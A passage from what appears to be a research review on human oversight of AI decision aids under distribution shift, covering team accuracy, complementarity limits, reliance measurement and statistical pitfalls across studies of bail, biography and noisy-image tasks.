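Suppose that a shift lowered the AI's accuracy by 13.4 points on each of the three tasks, the same drop as in the bail data. If g and l stayed the same, the team's gain over the unaided person would fall from 3.5 to 1.2 points on book reviews, from 7.4 to 4.1 on beer reviews and from 11.1 to 5.9 on the LSAT. The team would still be more accurate than the unaided person on all three tasks. On book reviews, the AI's accuracy would have to drop by about 21 points before the team did worse.

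These projections assume that g and l do not change under shift, which is doubtful because participants learned after each review whether they had been right. If the AI had become much less accurate, they would probably have noticed and begun to ignore it, which would lower both g and l. Overseers in a court, however, might wait months for such feedback.

The AI's errors in this experiment were also unusually easy for people to catch. Riedl and Weidmann calculated the accuracy of an ideal team that takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and an unaided person's answer otherwise. Their figures of 96.9 percent for book reviews and 97.8 percent for beer reviews imply that unaided people were right on about 81 and 86 percent of the reviews the AI got wrong, partly because Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous reviews. Yet real teams achieved only 38 percent of the possible improvement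 over the better of the person and the AI on book reviews, 36 percent on beer reviews, and 21 percent on the LSAT. When unaided people are near chance on the cases the AI gets wrong, as they may be with young defendants, bad advice can't lower their accuracy as much.

Averaging g or l also obscures large differences between people. Riedl and Weidmann separated each participant's judgment from their deference, which is how much better the participant did when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Deference varied about half as much as judgment on the book reviews and nearly as much on the other two tasks.

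The person who uses an AI aid best on familiar cases may not use it best on shifted ones. In an invented example, a deferential user agrees with 95 percent of the AI's correct predictions and 85 percent of its wrong ones, while a sceptical user agrees with 80 percent of the correct ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. When the AI is right on 84 percent of cases, the deferential user is right on 82 percent and the sceptic on 75 percent. If the AI's accuracy drops to 55 percent, the deferential user falls to 59 percent and the sceptic to about 67 percent. An institution that picked its overseers by their results on routine cases would therefore pick the deferential user, who does worse on the shifted cases.

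### Cases are a sample too

Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people in each condition and compared conditions with t-tests. These tests account for uncertainty from the choice of participants but not from the choice of reviews or questions, since everyone working on a task saw the same ones. The conclusions therefore apply to those 50 reviews or 20 questions, whereas readers usually want to know about reviews or logic questions in general.

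Adding participants doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only a few cases. If the benefit of advice varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the choice of cases alone would give the average benefit in a 20-case study a standard error of about 4.5 points, whether 100 people took part or 10,000. With 180 cases, that error would fall to about 1.5 points.

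When Riedl and Weidmann treated both people and cases as samples, the teams' advantage over the better of the AI and the unaided person was 3.6 points on book reviews (95 percent interval 1.0 to 6.6), 4.8 points on beer reviews (1.0 to 7.2), and 4.2 points on the LSAT (−2.1 to 9.9). Complementarity therefore extends beyond the particular reviews tested, but 20 LSAT questions are too few to establish it for the LSAT. The harm from wrong advice remained on all three tasks.

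Even the LSAT interval is probably too narrow, because the reanalysis held the AI's accuracy fixed at 65 percent while varying the questions. The AI answered 13 of 20 questions correctly, so as an estimate of its accuracy on LSAT questions in general, 65 percent has a standard error of about 11 points.

Chance differences in case difficulty are a particular problem when comparing familiar and shifted cases. A researcher comparing two kinds of explanation can use the same reviews for both, so easy reviews raise accuracy about equally in each condition. Familiar and shifted cases are necessarily different, so if the shifted sample happens to include several easy ones, nothing in the design corrects for them.

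Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving each participant a new random draw from their 360 cases. But their analysis of variance included only distribution type and explanation type as factors, with no term for the individual case. Its very small p-values therefore probably overstate how sure we can be that another 360 cases would give the same result.

A more thorough analysis gives each case its own term in the statistical model. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for 1,277 people judging whether a human or an AI had written each of 678 texts. Its model accounts for differences in people's accuracy and in the texts' difficulty. A study of shift should also let the effect of the advice vary between cases, as Riedl and Weidmann do, because advice doesn't necessarily help on a hard case.

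The number of AI errors in the test set matters as much as the total number of cases. The reanalysis's estimates of l depend on eight book reviews, eight beer reviews and seven LSAT questions, so the break-even points above are rough. Researchers still use small sets. For two of their studies, Cohen and colleagues chose ten items so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Shifted cases help because the AI makes more errors on them. An AI that is right on 55 percent of 180 cases makes 81 errors, enough to estimate the harm from wrong advice fairly well.

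When researchers choose cases to give the AI a particular accuracy, they set p by hand, so the team's overall accuracy and all three scores apply only to that mix of correct and wrong advice. Readers can recalculate them for a different mix if the paper reports results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, again assuming that behaviour stays the same.

### What theory rules out

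Some limits on complementarity follow from mathematics alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises 2022 results from Donahue and colleagues, who divide cases into types and give each party an error rate for each type. In that framework, complementarity is impossible if both parties' error rates are the same for every type, or if one party is at least as good as the other on every type.

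A shift can make complementarity possible, because the AI may be better on familiar cases and the person on shifted ones. But the potential gain can be tiny. In the bail task, using the AI for the familiar cases and unaided people for the shifted ones would beat using the AI for everything by less than half a point.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study yes-or-no questions on which each party states calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. A fixed rule then turns these probabilities into a decision, for example by averaging them or by following the more confident party. The paper proves that any such rule will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

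Calibration describes a party's predictions as a whole, so it doesn't show who is right when the other party disagrees. Suppose an AI gives 100 defendants a 70 percent chance of keeping to their terms, and 70 of them do. A judge disagrees with the AI on 20 of the 100. The judge is right on all 20 if they are among the 30 who violate their terms, and wrong on all 20 if they are among the 70 who don't, but the AI is equally well calibrated either way.

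This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also doesn't cover a person who reads the case file and so has more to go on than two probabilities. It allows one safe arrangement, in which one party decides and the other steps in only when certain. A person who overrules the AI only on obvious mistakes fits this arrangement if their certainty is justified.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if the correlation between the two parties' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule that uses their answers and confidence can achieve complementarity. The mathematics behind this threshold is wrong. For two parties who are each right 80 percent of the time, the printed formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1 and the text puts the threshold at 0.8. According to a footnote, the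 formula is exact only near chance accuracy, but even there the paper's formula for the best possible team gives 75 percent accuracy to two parties who are both guessing at random. Correlated errors do make complementarity harder to achieve, but this threshold is not a reliable way to decide whether a planned team can work.

Peng and colleagues argue that guarantees beyond the safe arrangement require data on how the two parties' predictions and the true outcomes are related. An institution could use such data to learn when to trust each party. But if the data came from familiar cases, the parties might disagree in different ways on shifted cases, and the rule for combining their predictions would then be out of distribution along with the AI.

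## Measured team accuracy on shifted cases

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, teams were less accurate than the AI on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on shifted cases, but teams never significantly outperformed the AI. People who saw the AI's advice identified professions more accurately than unaided people, in both familiar and shifted biographies, and predicted recidivism about as accurately. No group with live advice did significantly worse than unaided people on shifted cases, so this experiment does not support the claim that the benefit of teaming reverses out of distribution.

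### Teams against the AI

The table shows how far unaided people were ahead of the AI (+) or behind it (−), in percentage points.

| Task | Familiar cases | Shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | −7.5 | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | −5.5 | −1.6 |
| BIOS | −20.6 | −8.2 |

Among people who never saw the AI's predictions, accuracy relative to the AI's improved by 8.4 points in ICPSR, 3.9 in COMPAS and 12.4 in BIOS. A similar improvement among people who did see the predictions is therefore weak evidence that they were overseeing the AI well.

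Liu and colleagues compared each of their six groups with the AI on the same cases, using t-tests corrected for the number of comparisons. On familiar cases, every group in every task was less accurate than the AI (p < 0.001). On shifted biographies, every group was still less accurate (p < 0.001). On shifted recidivism cases, four of the six groups were more accurate than the AI in ICPSR and one was in COMPAS, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

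The paper calls all six groups "human-AI teams", although three of them saw no predictions while making their decisions. The introduction's claim that teams can "occasionally outperform" the AI on shifted recidivism cases rests on five small leads, three of which came from those groups. The largest lead in ICPSR came from people who had used the interactive explanations in training and then worked without help.

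The narrowing of the gap is better established. In all three tasks, the three groups with live advice fell short of the AI by significantly less on shifted cases than on familiar ones. The paper's text reports that the gap narrowed significantly in every COMPAS condition (p < 0.001), but the caption of the COMPAS figure makes an exception for people with no AI assistance. The caption is probably right. If those people disagreed with the AI on 40 to 50 percent of cases, the 3.9-point change has a standard error of about two points, which is too large for such a small p-value.

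The gap between the groups and the AI narrowed on shifted cases because the groups lost less accuracy than the AI did. The groups did not improve on these cases in either task. In ICPSR, five of the six groups were significantly less accurate on shifted cases than on familiar ones. In COMPAS, only the group with no assistance showed a significant drop.

### Teams against unaided people

Liu and colleagues compared the six groups, separately for familiar and shifted cases, to see whether assistance helped. In the recidivism tasks, they found no significant differences between groups. The p-values for ICPSR were 0.432 on familiar cases and 0.184 on shifted ones, and those for COMPAS were 0.274 and 0.430.

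These results rule out a large benefit but not a modest one. By a rough calculation, with 216 people in each of the six groups, a difference between two groups had to be at least four points to be significant in the follow-up test. The test would probably have missed a gain as small as the 3.5 points that teams in Bansal and colleagues' study achieved on book reviews.

The lack of benefit is more surprising on familiar cases than on shifted ones. On familiar cases, someone who copied the AI would have scored 7.5 points higher than unaided people in ICPSR and 5.5 points higher in COMPAS. On shifted cases, they would have scored 0.9 points lower in ICPSR and 1.6 points higher in COMPAS. Since copying the advice would have made little difference on shifted cases, we can infer little from a null result there about how well people used it.

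In BIOS, all three groups with live advice were significantly more accurate on familiar biographies than all three groups without it (p < 0.001). On shifted biographies the same pattern held at p < 0.05, except that people who had interactive explanations in training and static help during the test did not differ significantly from people with no assistance.

An overseer doesn't need much skill to do better with an AI than unaided people do. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies find this gain mainly because the AI is more accurate than the participants, who could improve just by always following it. In BIOS, copying every prediction would have gained 20.6 points on familiar biographies and 8.2 on shifted ones. Every group gained less than that because none matched the AI's accuracy.

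The benefit of advice in BIOS may also have shrunk under shift. Unaided people were significantly more accurate on the short, shifted biographies than on the familiar ones, while people with live advice were not. If aided accuracy stayed about the same, the gap between aided and unaided accuracy narrowed, as expected when an AI gets worse and people treat its advice much as before. But the two groups that trained with the AI and then worked alone were not significantly more accurate on the short biographies either, so live advice can't be the whole explanation.

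### Photographs that people see better than the model

Unaided people were barely better than chance on shifted recidivism cases, so they could add little to a model's predictions. Distorted photographs are a more promising test of human-AI teams, because people can recognise many images that a classifier mislabels.

Steyvers and colleagues collected 28,997 classifications of their noisy photographs, and participants rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. People and classifiers failed on different images even when their overall accuracy was similar. For some photographs, all six people who judged the image were right and highly confident, while at most one of the five classifiers was right. For others, at least four classifiers were right, while at most one of the six people was right and all six had low confidence.

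Nobody in this experiment saw the AI's advice, so the experiment measures how much a person and a classifier could achieve together, not how people use advice. The researchers fitted a statistical model that merged one person's answer with one classifier's, then tested it on images they had not used to fit it. Their standard was stricter than beating the person and the classifier alone, because a mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers, each merged in the same way.

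In their model, each party gives every possible label an internal score. Let s_H and s_M be the strength of the person's and the classifier's signals, meaning how far the correct label's average score stands above the others, relative to the noise in the scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the two parties' scores. The strength of the combined signal, r, is then given by:

r² = (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ·s_H·s_M) / (1 − ρ²)

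A higher r means a more accurate pair. If both members are equally strong, the formula reduces to r = s√(2/(1 + ρ)), so a pair gains more when its members' scores are less correlated. Typical correlations were about 0.33 between a person and a classifier, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two classifiers. Pairing equally strong members therefore strengthens the signal by 23 percent for a person and a classifier, 11 percent for two people and 8 percent for two classifiers.

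This advantage disappears if one party is much weaker. With the same correlations, a mixed pair beats two people only if the classifier's signal is at least about 79 percent as strong as the person's, and it beats two classifiers only if the person's signal is at least about 72 percent as strong as the classifier's. Steyvers and colleagues describe this as a relatively narrow band, and AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of their five networks, sometimes fell outside it. A shift that greatly weakens an AI's signal could also put it outside the band, and a second person would then be a better partner.

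A mixed pair only has to beat both of its own members to meet the more usual standard. The formula shows that an ideal combination does at least as well as the better member, because r² − s_H² = (s_M − ρ·s_H)²/(1 − ρ²), which is never negative, and the same holds with H and M swapped. Real teams have no such guarantee. The statistical model learned how to weigh the two members from correctly labeled noisy images, but an institution facing a new kind of case has no such labels at first.

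Confidence ratings contributed a lot to combined accuracy, particularly on the hardest images. Combining only the two parties' answers gave an accuracy of 89.5 percent at the lowest noise level and 63.6 percent at the highest. Adding both parties' confidence and a correction for each one's typical mistakes raised these figures to 93.3 and 74.8 percent.

How much of this applies to out-of-distribution cases depends on what the classifiers were trained on. The main result comes from the lowest noise level and from classifiers that had already made one full training pass through noisy images, so the distortion was not new to them. The researchers also made 320 comparisons across different noise levels, amounts of retraining and pairs of classifiers. A quarter of these used classifiers that had not been trained on noisy images, but the paper's main comparison plots all 320 together.

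Retraining also changed which party was stronger. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses the same photographs and classifiers with one training pass. It reports that people outperformed the machines at the lowest noise level, but most of the machines outperformed people at the highest. A test of human oversight needs the reverse, with the most distorted images being harder for the classifiers than for people.

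### When people saw the classifier's advice

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment in which participants saw the AI's advice on screen. The 132 crowdworkers each sorted 256 photographs into the same 16 categories. Each photograph had one of eight noise levels, from none to very heavy. Participants completed four cycles of 48 images with advice followed by 16 without it, for a total of 192 images with the AI and 64 alone.

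The advice came from one of three versions of the VGG-19 network, with 44 people assigned to each. Classifier A was less accurate than people, B about as accurate, and C more accurate. A grid on the screen showed all 16 categories, with darker green for those in which the classifier was more confident. Participants chose a category, rated their confidence, and then saw the correct answer.

People were more accurate with advice from any of the classifiers than without it. The improvement was larger with the more accurate classifiers, but even A helped. People working with A were also more accurate than A itself, so these teams achieved complementarity with an AI that was less accurate than they were. With B and C, team accuracy was much closer to the classifier's own.

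Tejeda Lemus and colleagues then compared the teams with an ideal team that gets an image right whenever either the person or the classifier does. They describe the real teams as close to this ideal at each level of classifier accuracy. Teams did much worse in Bansal and colleagues' data, where Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis found that they achieved between 21 and 38 percent of the possible improvement.

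They offer three explanations for this success:

- People are experts at recognising everyday objects and have a good sense of when they can't make one out.
- Having to rate their confidence made participants think about how strong their evidence was.
- Seeing the correct answer after every image taught them how accurate the classifier was and when to believe its confidence.

All three are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them, because every participant had the same kind of task, rated their confidence and received feedback. The researchers note that immediate feedback is often impossible in practice. They also admitted only crowdworkers who could classify at least four of five noisy images correctly without the AI, with two attempts allowed. This removed people who were clicking at random, but it probably also removed some honest participants with poor unaided accuracy.

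A more serious limit, for the question of shift, is that all three classifiers had trained on every noise level in the experiment and differed only in how long they had trained. The noisy photographs were difficult for them but still resembled their training data. The experiment therefore shows that people can make good use of a weak AI, but not that they can cope with one working outside its training data. A classifier trained only on clean photographs may not show the low confidence, displayed as pale squares, that one trained on noisy images can learn to show when users should be wary.

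In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI was right 66 percent of the time, but some were better than others at giving their correct answers more confidence than their wrong ones. The experiment measured this ability by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When AUC was 0.1 higher, the team's accuracy was about two points higher relative to the better of the person and the AI. A shift that makes an AI's confidence less informative could therefore reduce the team's accuracy even if the AI's own accuracy stays the same.

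### Animals the classifier never learned

Entirely new classes are a clearer test of unfamiliarity. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 crowdworkers to monitor a model that labelled animals as cats or dogs. In each round, participants saw 15 labelled images for 18 seconds and could change any label to "cat", "dog" or "other". The model mislabelled five images per round. Half of the participants saw it confuse cats and dogs, and the other half saw it mislabel squirrels and other small mammals, which it had never learned to classify.

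Participants corrected an average of 4.25 of the five errors on untrained animals, such as a squirrel labelled "dog", compared with 4.57 of the five on cats and dogs (p = 0.001). The group that saw untrained animals also spent slightly less time on each correction, 9.1 seconds instead of 9.6. Harris and colleagues suggest that people who understood why the model was failing became complacent and scanned the images less carefully, but say that a difference this small could be due to chance. The two groups also saw different pictures, and no one sorted either set without the model's labels, so the untrained animals may just have taken longer to sort correctly.

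In both groups, the team was far more accurate than the model, which labelled ten out of 15 images correctly (67 percent). The bonus payments allow a rough estimate of team accuracy. Participants started with a five-dollar bonus and lost 25 cents for every image that was wrong at the end of a round. The average bonus of $3.30 implies about seven wrong images out of 75, or about 91 percent accuracy. Only about three of the seven were model errors that participants failed to correct. The rest would be images that the model had labelled correctly and the participant had changed.

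In both groups, a yellow border marked low-confidence labels and a green border marked high-confidence ones. Every wrong label had a yellow border, an advantage that users of an ordinary classifier would lack. Some participants said they concentrated on the yellow images and left the green ones to the model, while others checked everything.

An ordinary classifier usually reports the probability it assigns to its chosen label as its confidence. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that in practice this probability need not match the label's accuracy, which leads to overconfident errors. A model whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has to divide its probability between them, so it can label a squirrel a dog with 95 percent confidence. The image would then have a green border, and a participant who checked only images with yellow borders would miss the error.

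Harris and colleagues' experiment has no group with ordinary confidence scores, so it can't show how many of those errors people would catch. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) included such a group in a similar task, but that group saw only cats and dogs. The paper analyses participants' written comments and summarises earlier experiments in which people performed better with a model whose confidence tracked its accuracy. Ordinary scores would therefore probably lower the correction rate on animals the model wasn't trained on too, but neither experiment tested ordinary scores with those animals.

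### How well people do without the AI

The results differ mainly by how accurate unaided people are on the shifted cases, both in absolute terms and relative to the AI. In the shifted bail cases, people were right 55.9 percent of the time and the AI 55.0 percent, where guessing gives 50. Because both were so close to chance, they had little knowledge to combine, and their teams did no better than either alone. Similar accuracy is therefore not enough for complementarity. People and the AI were closer in accuracy on these cases than anywhere else in the experiment, but only because both did badly.

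On shifted biographies, people knew enough to pick the right answer out of five 68.4 percent of the time. But the AI was right 76.6 percent of the time, so it could raise their accuracy more easily than they could raise its accuracy. Teams beat the AI where people were clearly more accurate than it was, as they were with classifier A and presumably on the squirrels, which the model always got wrong.

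High average accuracy isn't enough if people fail on the same cases as the AI. Even people who correctly judge the cases the AI gets wrong when working alone can still get them wrong after seeing its advice. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, wrong predictions made people less accurate.

People's accuracy survives some shifts partly because people themselves define the correct answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish tasks in which people ultimately define the right answer, such as recognising objects, from tasks in which it depends on later events, such as whether a defendant comes to court. A photograph counts as a cat because people see a cat in it, so human accuracy starts high and survives any change that leaves the animal visible. In the pilot interviews for the experiment, participants felt that a biography contained enough information to identify a profession, but that the bail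 profiles left out much of what mattered.

None of these experiments varied unaided accuracy while holding everything else constant. Participants in the noisy-image study also received feedback on every answer, saw the AI's confidence, and made nearly 200 assisted decisions. Those in the recidivism study saw coloured highlights but no confidence scores, learned the correct answers only during a short training phase, and made 20 decisions. These conditions could explain some of the difference between the two results. Repeating the noisy-image study without the feedback and confidence display would show how much. Adding them to the recidivism study might change little, because neither would supply the facts missing from the profiles.

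## Measuring whether people override the aid more

A team's accuracy doesn't show whether the AI's advice changed its decisions. To find out whether people follow an aid less on out-of-distribution cases, researchers often count how many final answers match the AI's. Liu and colleagues found that agreement was about ten percentage points lower on out-of-distribution recidivism cases than on in-distribution ones, but slightly higher on out-of-distribution biographies. They suggest that people in the recidivism tasks seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong. But agreement in the bail task also dropped among people who had never seen any of the AI's predictions, so recognition can't fully explain the drop.

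### Agreement without advice

Reliance is narrower than agreement because it covers only cases in which the advice made a difference. A participant who already expects a defendant to miss a court date, and then sees the AI predict the same, agrees with the AI without relying on it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers can't separate reliance from an outcome that would have happened anyway unless they know how people perform both before and after seeing the advice.

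People often make the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its predictions. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, used biographies from the same five professions as Liu and colleagues' task. They picked 30 that their model had misclassified and asked 12 volunteers to label them without seeing its predictions. On 11 of the 30, the volunteers' most common answer was the same wrong profession the model had chosen. Zhang and colleagues dropped those 11 from their experiment, because agreement with the model on them would have looked like overreliance even if participants had ignored the model.

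Not every study takes this precaution. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on tutoring decisions, counts people as overreliant whenever they are wrong on a question that the AI also got wrong. It therefore reports an overreliance rate even for a control group that saw no AI suggestions, which is actually that group's error rate on those questions. The rate was significantly higher in the groups that saw suggestions, and the suggestions caused the difference.

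The bail data suggest how large agreement without advice can be. On familiar cases, Liu and colleagues' participants tended to agree with the AI's wrong predictions at least as often as with its correct ones. Suppose that the two rates were equal, at x, in the group that never saw the AI. With two possible answers, that group's accuracy h and the AI's accuracy p then give:

x = (h + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

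Putting in 60.9 percent for the people and 68.4 percent for the AI gives an x of about 80 percent, so these people matched about that share of the AI's predictions without seeing them. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have matched only 54 percent. They presumably matched more because they and the AI used the same few facts, such as an earlier failure to appear.

### Isolating the effect of the advice

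One remedy is to record each person's answer before and after the advice. Cases where the first answer already matches the AI's can't be used to measure reliance, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* leaves them out. When the two answers differ and one is correct, the person can keep a correct answer, switch from it to the AI's wrong one, keep a wrong answer, or switch from it to the AI's correct one. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person's final answer matches the AI's.

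The alternative is to compare people who see the advice with a similar group who don't. Let B be agreement without the advice and A agreement with it. The estimated switch fraction, s, is then:

s = (A − B)/(1 − B)

The numerator is how much the advice increased agreement with the AI, and the denominator is how much people disagreed with the AI without the advice. The estimate assumes that advice never pushes people away from the AI's answer.

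Dividing by the room for change matters when comparing familiar with shifted cases. In the invented example below, unaided people match the AI on 80 percent of familiar cases and 70 percent of shifted ones. People who see the advice switch to the AI's answer in 40 percent of their disagreements with it on both kinds of case.

| | Familiar cases | Shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without advice | 80% | 70% |
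| Agreement with advice | 88% | 82% |
| Agreement added by the advice | 8 points | 12 points |
| Final answers that override the AI | 12% | 18% |
| Switch fraction | 40% | 40% |

People are just as willing to give way to the AI on shifted cases as on familiar ones, but they initially disagree with it more often. As a result, agreement among advised people falls by six points and the number of overrides rises by half, which a researcher might misread as greater wariness. The advice also adds more agreement on shifted cases than on familiar ones, which could be mistaken for greater reliance.

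*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both remedies, depending on whether a dataset includes first answers. Where it doesn't, the analysis uses a control group to estimate the acceptance rate for each case, and sets the rate to zero when advised people moved away from the AI's answer. This biases the average upward. If advice had no effect, chance would still produce small positive and negative rates, and replacing the negative ones with zeros would leave an average above zero. Researchers who compare familiar and shifted cases should keep the negative values, because the size of the bias may differ between the two.

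Recording people's first answers may also change how much they rely on the aid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have each person's own prediction from before the advice, partly to prevent people from anchoring on the AI and neglecting their own view. But many aids show their advice immediately. People who have just committed to an answer may defend it, so an experiment that records first answers could find less reliance than the same aid would produce in a court or clinic. The control-group method keeps the normal order of events, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

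Researchers need to count overrides of correct and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so less than a third of the overrides were of wrong advice. The experiment's different interfaces changed how often participants followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. A higher override rate on out-of-distribution cases could similarly mean that people reject more advice, whether it is correct or wrong.

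The separate rates for correct and wrong advice also need to be compared with how people answer unaided. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked at questions on which their model had low confidence, and showed some participants its two most likely answers. These participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was correct and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong, but some of them would have chosen the same wrong answer unaided. Compared with unaided accuracy, seeing the model's answers helped people when the model was right and gave no significant benefit when it was wrong.

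### What the bail and biography data show

In ICPSR, the bail task, people agreed with the AI significantly less often on shifted cases in all six of Liu and colleagues' groups, including the three that saw no predictions while deciding. In COMPAS, agreement was significantly lower in all three groups that saw no predictions while deciding, but in only one of the three that did. If people had rejected more predictions because they found them less convincing for young defendants, the drop should have been clearest in the groups that saw predictions while deciding.

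Changes in people's own answers can produce a drop like this. Both the AI and unaided people were closer to guessing on the younger defendants, so their answers would match less often. In ICPSR, if their errors were unrelated, this alone would lower agreement from 54 to about 51 percent. Much of the rest of the drop probably comes from young defendants' short records, which often lack the strong signs that people and the AI both use.

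ICPSR participants who never saw the AI's predictions agreed with them on an estimated 80 percent of familiar cases. If agreement fell ten points on shifted cases, these participants would have matched roughly 74 percent of the AI's correct predictions and 66 percent of its wrong ones. When their answers differed from the AI's, they would have been right about half the time, compared with about a third of the time on familiar cases. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' significance tests, in which the participants' agreement with wrong predictions was significantly lower on shifted cases than on familiar ones, but their agreement with correct predictions was not.

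Part of the paper's interpretation still holds. People's own judgments differed from the AI's more often for young defendants, especially where the AI was wrong, so they had some information that the AI lacked. An overseer could use that information without any sense of when the AI is unreliable. But the information was limited, since these people did little better than chance on the shifted cases.

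Seeing the AI's predictions may have made it harder for people to use this information. On shifted ICPSR cases, agreement with correct predictions was significantly higher than agreement with wrong ones in two of the three groups without live predictions, but in only one of the three groups with them. (For COMPAS, the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which groups showed this difference.)

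The clearest evidence about reliance comes from comparing groups on the same cases. On shifted biographies, all three groups with live predictions agreed with the AI's mistakes significantly more often than all three groups without them. In ICPSR, all three groups with live predictions did so significantly more often than the people who had no assistance and those who had seen interactive explanations only in training. In COMPAS, two of the three groups with live predictions did so significantly more often than every group without them. So in all three tasks, seeing live predictions led people to agree with more of the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, even if they sensed that the AI was weaker there.

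Advised people may still have sensed a difference. If agreement with the aid fell by exactly ten points among both advised and unaided people, the formula for s would imply that advised people had become less willing to switch to the aid's answer. In the invented example, advised agreement would fall from 88 to 78 percent instead of 82, and the switch fraction s would fall from 40 to about 27 percent. "About ten points" across two tasks is too imprecise to show whether this happened.

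Liu and colleagues' data could settle this question. The test would be whether showing predictions changes people's agreement with the AI's mistakes by a different amount on shifted cases than on familiar ones. The fairest comparison is between groups with the same training, such as the group that had static help throughout and the group that had it only in training. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between people and between cases, the difference in effect between familiar and shifted cases would have a standard error of about three points in ICPSR, so a difference of more than six points would probably be detectable. The paper compares familiar with shifted cases within each group, and compares groups within each kind of case, but doesn't report a test of the interaction between group and kind of case.

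The biography task has the same problem, except that agreement was higher on the shifted cases, which were short biographies. The difference was usually less than two points and was significant only in the group with static help throughout. For correct predictions alone, the increase was significant in five of the six groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer texts made people more confident in themselves and so more willing to overrule the AI when it was correct. But the evidence for the increase was strongest (p < 0.001) in two groups with no live advice to overrule, one that never saw the AI and one that had seen its predictions only in training. Unaided people were more accurate on short biographies, so they matched more correct predictions by being right more often.

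### Relying more where people feel weaker

Another 2021 experiment, Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!*, studied covariate shift. According to Zhang and colleagues' later summary, people relied more on the model for out-of-distribution cases because they thought their own performance was worse there. Zhang and colleagues don't say how large the increase was or whether Chiang and Yin measured it by agreement or by switching, so it is hard to compare directly with the results above.

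The reason Zhang and colleagues give is plausible. They also cite work by Parkes, who found that reliance on a decision aid rose with a task's perceived difficulty, not its objective complexity. They conclude that research consistently links difficulty with reliance. However, another study they cite, by Cao and Huang, found that people looked at AI recommendations for longer on harder tasks but did not agree with them more.

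Relying more on advice when one's own judgment gets worse is sensible if the adviser's judgment stays reliable. Under distribution shift, both can get worse at once, as they did in the bail task. A participant who noticed only that young defendants were harder to judge would have relied on the AI more just as it lost its accuracy advantage. A 2026 study by Di Prisco and Dello Russo, summarised in IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, suggests the same for rare circumstances in general.

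The result is more troubling because Chiang and Yin's participants knew about the shift and so had a reason to doubt the model. Being told that a case is unusual may also make people doubt themselves. If so, overseers who are told about a shift also need some idea of how much it affects the AI compared with them.

### Adjusting familiar and shifted predictions alike

People may also fail to distinguish outliers, where the AI extrapolates beyond its training data, from ordinary cases. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues studied numerical predictions, which people can adjust up or down instead of accepting or rejecting them. Ideally, people would adjust the AI's prediction more on outliers than on ordinary cases.

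In the first online experiment, some participants faced a mixture of ordinary and outlying cases, while others faced only one kind. Those who faced the mixture made adjustments that were too similar across the two kinds. Their predictions were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible ones than those of participants who faced only one kind, or about two and a half times as far. A percentage increase can look large when the starting error is small, so these figures alone do not show how serious the mistakes would be in practice.

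Suppose, for example, that an AI overestimates demand by two units for ordinary products and by ten for unusual ones. Someone who sees only one kind of product can learn roughly how much to subtract. Someone who sees both and subtracts six every time will overcorrect the ordinary predictions by four units and undercorrect the unusual ones by four.

The comparison with the single-kind groups shows that people could make better adjustments when they didn't have to sort the cases. They seem to have had trouble recognizing outliers. A later experiment in the same paper supports this, since a warning that marked outliers reduced the error by an average of 35 percent.

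*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by three of the same four researchers, confirmed the related habit of constant weighting. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and the habit increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

People can give the AI's predictions the same weight every time and still end up further from some predictions than from others. Suppose that the AI predicts 100 for each of two products, and a person whose own estimates are 110 and 140 moves halfway to the AI's prediction each time. The final answers are 105 and 120, which differ from the AI's prediction by 5 and 20, although the person trusted the AI equally in both cases. A bigger departure from the AI on shifted cases may therefore only reflect a bigger initial difference of opinion, which is the same problem that affects agreement. *Measuring and mitigating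 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual remedy, weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. In this example it is one half for both products.

### How people judge a model without feedback

Whether people override an aid more under shift depends partly on how they judge it. Overseers often learn the true outcome late or never, so they have to judge the aid some other way. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people do this by comparing the aid's answers with their own confident ones.

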